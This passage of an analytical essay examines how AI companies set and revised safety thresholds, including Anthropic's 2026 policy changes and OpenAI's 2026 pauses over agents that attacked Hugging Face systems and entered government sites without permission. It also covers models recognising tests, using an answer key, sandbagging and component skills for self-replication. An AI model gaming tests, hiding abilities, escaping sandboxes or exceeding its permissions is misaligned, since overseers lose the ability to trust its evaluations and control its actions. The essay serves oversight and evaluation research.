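Anthropic acted on the biological threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first of its models released at that level. Its policy required the stricter safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. For Opus 4, it wrote that it did not yet know whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model did not.

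Anthropic's safeguards included separate programs that checked requests and answers as they came in and blocked a narrow class of content about weapons. The company also paid outsiders to look for ways around these checks. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that a theft would take long enough to be noticed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic prepared these safeguards in advance because it expected new models to face "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold".

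The activation means that testers could not rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, not that they found it could. If testers never clear a dangerous model and also fail to clear half of the harmless ones, "We cannot rule it out" is twice as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of only 2. If models become so knowledgeable that the tests clear none of them, the ratio falls to 1. The company would still have to add safeguards, but outsiders would learn nothing from the announcement about whether the model is dangerous.

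By February 2026, Anthropic was close to that position. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported had ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. The company kept its safeguards on as a precaution but admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry.

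A rule triggered by doubt makes sense for a company that wants to avoid a disaster, but it is poorly suited to settling an argument. Suppose a sceptic had promised to worry once a developer found that its model could help make a biological weapon. That promise did not require them to change their mind in May 2025.

Some critics were already accusing Anthropic of retreating when ASL-3 first came into force. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, also pointed out that such plans were voluntary because the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. On the main question, though, the company kept its word. When it could not rule out a dangerous capability, it did what it had said it would do. Anthropic later judged that the burden had been reasonable.

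### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for its February 2026 revision. Its tests had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The safeguards it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

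Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead rewrote the policy before any model reached those levels. It replaced the old commitments with a promise to report every three to six months on the risks from its models and the gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out and comment on it publicly. Anthropic chooses these experts, and at the time none of its models required a review.

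When tests are ambiguous, a company has good reason to change the "if" in an if-then commitment, either by moving the capability threshold or by switching on safeguards early, as Anthropic did in 2025. Ambiguity is a much weaker reason to change the "then", which is what the company promised to do once the threshold is reached. The difficulty of the safeguards is an even weaker reason to change it, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready is only needed when they are not ready. Anthropic also says it recognised from the outset that some of the later safeguards would probably be beyond a single company.

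The real change was political. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became this capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response. A company that pauses alone loses customers and influence while its rivals keep building the same thing, so the pause might do little for safety. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. It seems to have found that keeping its promise would require more sacrifice and achieve less than it had hoped, rather than learned something that made the promise wrong.

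On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a broad group of public figures accused it in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The statement says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the center led the statement. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

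The signatories include Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI threatens humanity, and Nate Soares, who thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. People who disagree this much about U can evidently agree that a company should not advertise promises it has withdrawn. Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development, also signed. A few signatories run or founded AI companies, which gives them an interest in a rival's reputation.

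The promise to pause can fairly be described as "weakened", but "quietly" is harder to justify, at least for the February revision, which Anthropic announced with a list of its own disappointments. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the press release, complains of a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its behaviour. But neither document sets out what a safe AI company would have to do, so Anthropic could not use them to show that it had become one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company maintained in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed.

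### OpenAI's rule for critical capabilities

OpenAI never withdrew its own promise to stop development, and in 2026 a model reached the point where the promise applied. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels of capability in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

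OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level, but the final decision rests on "holistic judgment", so an outsider with the framework and the scores might not reach the same verdict. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

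OpenAI had already changed what the framework covered. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources to a list of research topics, which have no thresholds. OpenAI said that researchers did not yet understand the danger well enough to measure it. The 2023 forecasters had found that their best crux was a question about these abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted at the time, called the new version clearer but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not say how sure the company had to be that they worked.

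### What triggered the pauses of 2026

About two and a half weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, says the company "cannot rule out" this level. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

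On 18 August the company announced a wider pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards it for success.) Its largest planned run was still on hold. The announcement attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra.

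OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ in emphasis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, says the company paused after the incident to make its training systems more secure. Forlini also notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model became Critical.

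The dates fit the second account better. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as the wording suggests, the pause began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results may have contributed to the pause. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the attack, was only at the High level, where the framework did not require a halt to development.

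| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Main reason given | Did the written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped some research models from running code or using tools with internet access (July) | The Hugging Face incident | No |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (by August) | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Probably not |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls (7 August) | It could not rule out the Critical level | Largely |
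| Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | A research model had gained limited internet access | No |
| Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | No published threshold |

The action of 7 August is the closest example of a threshold working as written, but OpenAI still continued any Astra work that met the new controls. The rules may have allowed this, because they require a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. They include no way for outsiders to tell when it has done so.

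On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the company's most serious. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of a well-protected operating system. A strict reader could ask whether these amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have applied its definition cautiously. In the same announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the public learned of both conclusions on the same day. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

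OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. When it identified Astra as a possible Critical model, it was still using the April 2025 version, and on 18 August it still described the update as something it would do.

The September pause had even less to do with the written levels. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without permission. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

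Most of these decisions were new judgements. The framework's main thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas OpenAI mostly paused because of what its models had done and how easily they had escaped. The framework warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, but it did not make an actual escape a reason to halt.

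### The rules OpenAI has added since

Some of OpenAI's new rules, from August, are more precise than its old thresholds. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so nobody has to prove danger first. The rule is triggered by behaviour and covers training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, not just models at the Critical level. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

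OpenAI proposed going further in late September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Its frontier training no longer had live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

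A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as does Anthropic's rule about capabilities it could not rule out. But someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and outsiders have less to check than they would with a number or a deadline. They can easily tell whether OpenAI has published a safety case, but it is much harder to tell whether a neutral reader would have accepted it.

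### Self-interest or better knowledge

This record is easy to read cynically, because the companies wrote the thresholds, measured their own models against them and amended them when they chose. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to pause, and nine months later raised more than $81 billion from investors. Daniel Litt also judged his own bet, on AI and mathematics, and said early that he expected to lose, but he had far less at stake than the companies. The independence of the staff who measure the models is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

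The companies can reply that the early thresholds were guesses. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks alone. Nobody knew in 2023 that the biology tests would become so uninformative, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate to get around a test. A company that followed its 2023 rules exactly might have put its effort in the wrong places. OpenAI's actions over the summer support this view, since it stopped on its own judgement when its written levels did not require it to.

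Companies that were only learning would be expected to tighten some rules and relax others, while companies that were only protecting themselves would be expected to relax whatever was about to become burdensome. Both have happened. OpenAI added costly monitoring, and its 2025 revision gave more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. Anthropic now publishes much more about its risks. But the one change that removed a company's obligation to stop came before the obligation had imposed any burden, and OpenAI's strictest new rules came after its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

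Better knowledge therefore justifies much of the rewriting, particularly of the tests, but it does less to justify leaving the decision to the company that benefits. A psychologist can change a preregistered analysis, but readers can compare the new plan with the old one and discount the result. Anthropic allows a similar comparison by keeping a public list of versions, many with the changes marked, though nobody outside the company has a vote on the changes. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between February and 8 July 2026, the last of them version 3.4.

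Under its own rules, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it is doing so and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is better than an open right to amend, because OpenAI named an acceptable reason before it needed one. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

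### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require such documents but mostly let the companies set the thresholds. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology site, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow their own framework. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for such frameworks.

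The duty to justify a change brings the law close to the definition of goalpost shifting, since a company must at least state a reason that others can judge. But a company can still change a rule before it has to follow it, and it can keep its more demanding promises in a different document. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". OpenAI published its equivalent in May 2026 and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

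OpenAI's legal document covers models it has released, but covers models it uses internally only in some cases. The August and September pauses concerned models in training. A promise to halt development during training may therefore be the hardest for a regulator to enforce, although it matters most if a model can do damage before release.

Both companies say they want governments to do more. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and supported two California bills that would set up independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Assessors who are not selling a model would then decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, which Anthropic found the hardest part of the job. They would still have to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

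## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies can amend their thresholds and also judge whether they have been met, but other people have found ways around their own commitments too. The table lists answers to the same four questions for each case. For the two companies, the last column covers conduct because they promised actions rather than beliefs.

| Case | Was the threshold clear? | Did the result meet it? | Did the parties accept the verdict? | Did they move as promised? |
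|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Fairly | Mixed | Mostly | No amount promised |
| Linda problem | Yes | Mixed | The data, but not their meaning | No amount promised |
| Income and happiness | Yes | Largely | Yes | Both narrowed their claims, but promised no amount |
| Political rigidity | No minimum effect | Undecided | The data, but not their meaning | Not recorded |
| Minority faces | Fairly | Yes | Apparently | Confidence converged, but no known promise |
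| Psychologists' views on replications | Yes | Varied by effect | Largely | Yes |
| Theories of consciousness | Mostly | Mixed | The data, but not their meaning | No probabilities recorded |
| Precognition | Yes | Yes, for chance | The panel did, some outsiders did not | No amount promised |
| Life on Mars | Yes, for one instrument | Yes | No | Most scientists set the criterion aside |
| Watts on temperature | No | Disputed | No | No |
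| Muller on temperature | Nothing written | – | Yes | Changed his mind without having promised to |
| 2022 tournament | Yes for forecasts, none for U | Several AI results came early | Not in dispute | No promise |
| Olympiad bet | Yes, apart from one condition | Yes | Yes | Impossible to tell |
| Caplan's and Litt's bets on AI ability | Fairly | Not yet settled | Both expect to lose | No promise |
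| METR question of 2023 | Partly | Not by December 2026 | No ruling yet | Not yet due |
| Virology test | Yes | Yes | Not in dispute | Apparently not, but different people answered |
| Laboratory trial | Yes | No detectable effect | The result, but not its relevance to newer models | Estimates fell, but nobody compared them with promises |
| Anthropic's safeguards | Partly | Anthropic could not rule it out | Yes | Added safeguards, later withdrew the promise to pause |
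| OpenAI's Critical level | Partly | Yes, in OpenAI's judgment | Yes | Largely |

Most parties described a result clearly enough, and most agreed afterwards on what the result had been. The last column has far fewer entries. Only the psychologists who predicted their own reactions to replications gave figures that somebody then checked.

### When people accepted a verdict

People conceded most reliably when the claim was narrow. The believers on the psi panel signed a conclusion about one procedure, Christiano conceded a bet about one contest, and Koch conceded a wager about one date. None of them had to give up the larger view that made the question interesting, which helps explain both why they conceded and why the concessions changed so little. Watts made a much broader commitment, offering to accept any result, and then rejected the result he got.

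It also helped when both sides trusted the measurement before they saw the result. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that the smartphone data were better than the Gallup data, and Caplan had little reason to distrust his own exams. But the Viking scientists had also agreed on Levin's measurement, and their agreement did not last once another instrument gave a conflicting result.

The cases support using an outside judge less than one might expect. Neutral researchers ran the consciousness experiment, and the theorists still disagreed about what it meant, because nobody had written a rule for combining the results. The psi panel had such a rule and did not need a judge. Litt, who judges his own bet, has not favoured himself. An outsider seems to matter most when the terms leave room for interpretation and the person interpreting them has a lot to lose, as with the AI companies.

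Caplan and Litt had little reputation at stake in their bets. Levin had spent decades defending his experiment, and Watts had built a following on the claim he was asked to give up. The amount of reputation at stake is hard to separate from the size of the claim, though, because people rarely risk their careers on small claims.

Verdicts that left both sides partly right were the easiest to sign. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. One arbiter thought the results tended to show that both sides "were perhaps exaggerating beforehand".

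That may be true of psychology, where many effects hold in some conditions and not in others. But we would hear the same thing if people agreed to collaborate only when they felt safe. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 researchers, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch and colleagues also suspect that people with shaky theories avoid such projects. The cases in the table have a similar bias. The features that went with accepted verdicts also usually occurred together, so we can't tell from the table which of them led people to accept the verdicts.

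### A test for fair revision

Duhem was right that a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions is wrong, so people need a way to tell a fair revision from an excuse. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he divided a scientific programme into a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists may defend the core by changing the belt, but each new version of the programme should predict something that neither the old version nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions should come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it met this standard and degenerating if it did not.

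Lakatos's example of success was Halley's comet, which returned when and where Newton's theory predicted, long after Halley had died. His example of failure was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries. When it came in Russia, they explained this with assumptions that Lakatos described as "cooked up after the event".

Disputes between two camps need a further condition, not found in Lakatos, that whoever introduces a new assumption must also apply it when it hurts their own case. A person can be right that a kind of test is unreliable and still be shifting the goalposts, if they raise the objection only after unwelcome results. So a revision is fair if it predicts something new and applies to both sides, and suspect if it only protects the claim.

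On the concerned side, one such revision is the argument that a model behaved well in a safety test because it recognised the test. This argument could excuse any reassuring result, but it also implies that the same model will behave worse if it stops thinking about being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, checked this in experiments described in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026). When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they inserted thoughts about being tested, it took fewer. A sceptic who took good behaviour at face value had no reason to expect this, so the revision passes the first part of the test for revisions.

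It passes the second part only if concerned people also apply it to alarming results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing models' awareness of a test altered their behaviour in directions that varied by model. Some models may therefore misbehave because they recognise that a scenario is artificial, so anyone who discounts good conduct in an obvious test should discount bad conduct there too. They needn't discount a demonstrated ability, since a model that breaks into a server during a test has that ability whether or not it knew about the test.

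A comparable revision on the sceptical side concerns autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, each testing a component of this ability. The best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. A sceptic can say that success on separate components doesn't show that a model can carry out the whole process.

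*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, supports the distinction. It compares RepliBench with a study that found some evidence for replication, and concludes that neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The distinction also predicts that component scores will keep rising while models still fail the whole task, which may surprise a concerned person. Neither study tested that prediction, so this revision deserves less credit than the other. It would become suspect if a model completed the chain in a realistic test and the sceptic replied that the real internet is different, without naming an obstacle that would stop the model. A sceptic who demands realistic conditions for a success should also doubt a failure in a small simulation, since hundreds of cooperating agents might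 do better.

Lakatos's test works slowly and never forces anyone to concede, because he allowed that a degenerating programme could recover. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, applies it to the Cogitate experiment and concludes that Dehaene was entirely rational to wait for the consortium's second experiment. That standard is reasonable for a theory of consciousness, but two people deciding whether to restrict an AI model also need a deadline.

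### Giving the assumptions a probability

A more precise safeguard is for the parties to state beforehand how much they trust each assumption. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose treating a joint test as a Bayesian update. Each study adds to a running score for every theory in the dispute, in a common measure of evidence, so no single study has to be decisive. The parties record their predictions along with the auxiliary assumptions and their probabilities. If a prediction fails, they can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much to doubt the theory and how much to doubt each assumption.

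Suppose someone is 70% sure of a theory and 90% sure of an assumption behind a test of it, such as that the instrument is sensitive enough. If both are true, the predicted result has a 95% chance of appearing. Otherwise it has a 50% chance. The result does not appear.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of no result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and assumption both true | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
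| Only the theory true | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.0350 |
| Only the assumption true | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.1350 |
| Neither true | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 |

The products add up to 0.2165, and the theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.0665 / 0.2165, or about 31%. If the theorist had been only 60% sure of the assumption, the theory's probability would have fallen to about 52%. A theorist who decides after the failure that the instrument was never very good can keep about 20 percentage points of confidence that they should have lost, unless they recorded the 90% beforehand.

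The calculation also explains why some resistance to contrary evidence is reasonable. Gershman (2019) points out that such resistance can come from rational updating and not only from stubbornness. When evidence conflicts with a theory and an assumption taken together, someone with strong grounds for the theory and weak grounds for the assumption should mostly doubt the assumption.

A second collaboration on consciousness, INTREPID, has adopted part of this approach. It tests IIT against two theories that treat perception as a kind of prediction. According to one, active inference, what a person sees changes only when they actively sample the world. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test of this claim. People stare at the centre of a moving pattern until a face at the side seems to vanish. They then either look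 towards the place where it was, or keep still while the display moves to give their eyes the same image.

Active inference predicts, with high confidence, that the face will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. IIT predicts, with low confidence, that eye movements will either make it reappear sooner or make no difference, and the remaining theory predicts the same with medium confidence. The researchers explain that a theory needs extra assumptions to make a prediction about an experiment designed for a rival, and that these assumptions lower confidence in the prediction. Dehaene and Tononi had made no such statement when the Cogitate results came in.

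The ratings are still only verbal, and a theorist who always says "low" risks very little but also gains little when right. The two rival theories also allow for the result that active inference predicts, so that result would hardly count against them. The researchers plan to judge the theories only after combining all the experiments, and may use the formal Bayesian scheme. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* doubts that such projects are a practical way to eliminate theories, because each takes years and tests only a few of the more than two dozen theories.

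### What a negative result is worth

AI models, unlike the faces on a screen in a psychology experiment, can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, which makes a negative result harder to interpret.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic's attempts to read a model's internal states, which showed signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a different test of a later model, about 9% of transcripts mentioned that it might be a test. The 26% and 9% figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how often models recognise a test without saying so, but reading what a model writes is probably not enough to tell whether it has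 recognised one.

A low score for bad behaviour can mislead if testing suppresses that behaviour. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and a company's limit is 10%. If testing lowers the rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, so the model passes despite exceeding the limit. Averaging more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

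A model might also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers tried to identify which models other researchers had trained to sandbag, and they misclassified all but one.

Suppose two people give a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. The test comes back negative. The probability that the model has the ability anyway is

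(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.675 ≈ 30%

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12, so it would have raised the probability from 50% to about 92%. A negative result cuts the odds by only a little more than half. If recognising the test lets the model hide the ability more often, so that the test detects it only 20% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to about 46%.

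Someone who was at 50% and still worries after a negative result is therefore not changing their standard after the fact, provided they said beforehand how often they thought the test would miss. Repeating the test helps only if the repeats would miss for different reasons. Two independent negatives would lower the 30% to 15%, but a model that recognises the first test will probably recognise an identical second one.

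### Finding the right question

Before two people can write a threshold, they have to find a question that matters to both. Mellers and her colleagues used language models to help find one in the dispute over minority faces. Disputants could go further and ask a model what the cruxes are.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the cruxes of their own forecasts. Models made 9 forecasts for each of 59 basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers compared forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They also asked a model to predict those questions without seeing any of the forecasts.

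The researchers then pooled the two lists and grouped equivalent questions. For the basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. For the Metaculus events, the figure was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Because both figures were lower than the shuffled ones, the predicted and actual cruxes were largely about different things. Before one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over free throws, but they differed over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

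The models that predicted the cruxes for the main results were mostly small, and for the Metaculus events the predictor wasn't given the web searches behind the forecasts. The study also counted every crux equally, so the cruxes the model missed may have been mostly trivial. Another benchmark, CruxBench, scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. Reber and colleagues report that the best model on CruxBench scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment at random.

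None of this shows that people are equally bad at predicting what would change their minds. But several of the concerned participants in 2023 also changed their forecasts for reasons they had not named in advance. Reber and colleagues got better results by looking for where finished arguments diverged. Two people could do the same by each writing out their full reasoning before choosing a question. A language model could then compare the texts, which would be closer to how Mellers and her colleagues used one.

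### A draft agreement on autonomous replication

The following terms are for a sceptic and a concerned person who disagree about autonomous replication. This ability was part of the best crux of 2023, but that question combined it with two others and left the judges to define "effective".

1. Claim: at least one AI model can copy itself onto computers it has obtained for itself, and keep the copies running without human help.
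2. Measurement: the model starts on one server in a sealed network that imitates cloud providers, payment services and identity checks. An attempt succeeds if the model sets up a copy elsewhere, that copy sets up another, and one of them is still running after seven days in which a defending team tries to remove them. The answer is yes if any model succeeds in at least three of twenty attempts, and otherwise no.
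3. Models: the most capable models of at least two leading developers, including unreleased ones, with their refusals switched off and some training on practice tasks.
4. Judge: a testing organisation that employs neither party runs the attempts. Each party names one member of a panel, and those two choose a third. The panel rules on the written terms alone.
5. Date: the panel rules by 31 December 2027. If too few developers take part, it gives no verdict and both parties keep their starting forecasts.
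6. Assumptions: the network is realistic enough for the result to hold outside it, and the testers would notice a model that was holding back. Each party records how far they trust both.
7. Forecasts: each party records their probability of U after either verdict and publishes a new one within 30 days of the ruling.
8. Amendments: before testing starts, both parties must agree to any change, publish the reason and date, and give new forecasts. After it starts, the panel may correct a fault without seeing the scores, and must also report the result under the original terms.
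9. Objections: a party who rejects the verdict must name a new observation that their objection predicts and the other party does not expect, with a date within a year. They must also accept the same objection against results they like.
10. Expiry: a no lapses after twelve months, but a yes does not lapse.

The figures below are invented, apart from the starting values of U, which are the medians from 2023.

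| | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the network is realistic enough | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that testers would notice a model holding back | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a yes, if the panel gives a verdict | 10% | 40% |
| U now | 0.10% | 25% |
| U after a yes | 0.50% | 34% |
| U after a no | 0.056% | 19% |

Both sets of forecasts are coherent. For the concerned party, 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 19% = 25%, and for the sceptic, 0.1 × 0.50% + 0.9 × 0.056% = 0.10%. A yes would multiply the sceptic's odds by five and the concerned party's by about one and a half, and widen the gap between their probabilities to 33.5 percentage points. The parties should commit to these multipliers and apply them to whatever odds they hold on the day before the ruling.

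The forecasts are conditional on the panel's verdict, not on whether the model really has the ability, so they already include each party's doubts about the test. If the panel's verdict is no, the concerned party can't justify returning to 25% by saying the model might have been hiding the ability, because they allowed for that when they wrote 19%. They would need new information, such as that the model had recognised the test far more often than they expected.

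The third clause depends on access that companies don't have to give. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that companies sometimes give it anyway. In a pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI was less forthcoming after the Hugging Face attack.

Cotra would probably object that it is too early to precommit to thresholds. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence, as scientists do when a field is young. This is a good argument against a threshold for "loss of control" in general. It is weaker against a claim as narrow as the one above, and running the test would itself produce the kind of evidence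 she wants.

Cotra's proposal also fills a gap in the agreement, under which outsiders so far have to trust the panel. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgment. She expects this to let rival companies learn from each other, bring in scientists who don't profit from moving fast, and expose investigators who are too friendly to the companies that invite them in. The agreement could therefore also require the testers to publish their methods, scores and transcripts, and to describe anything they remove. Cotra admits that full openness isn't possible. METR explained its methods in its report on the attack but did not publish its prompts or code, and the testers here would have to withhold any transcript that would teach other models how to pass.
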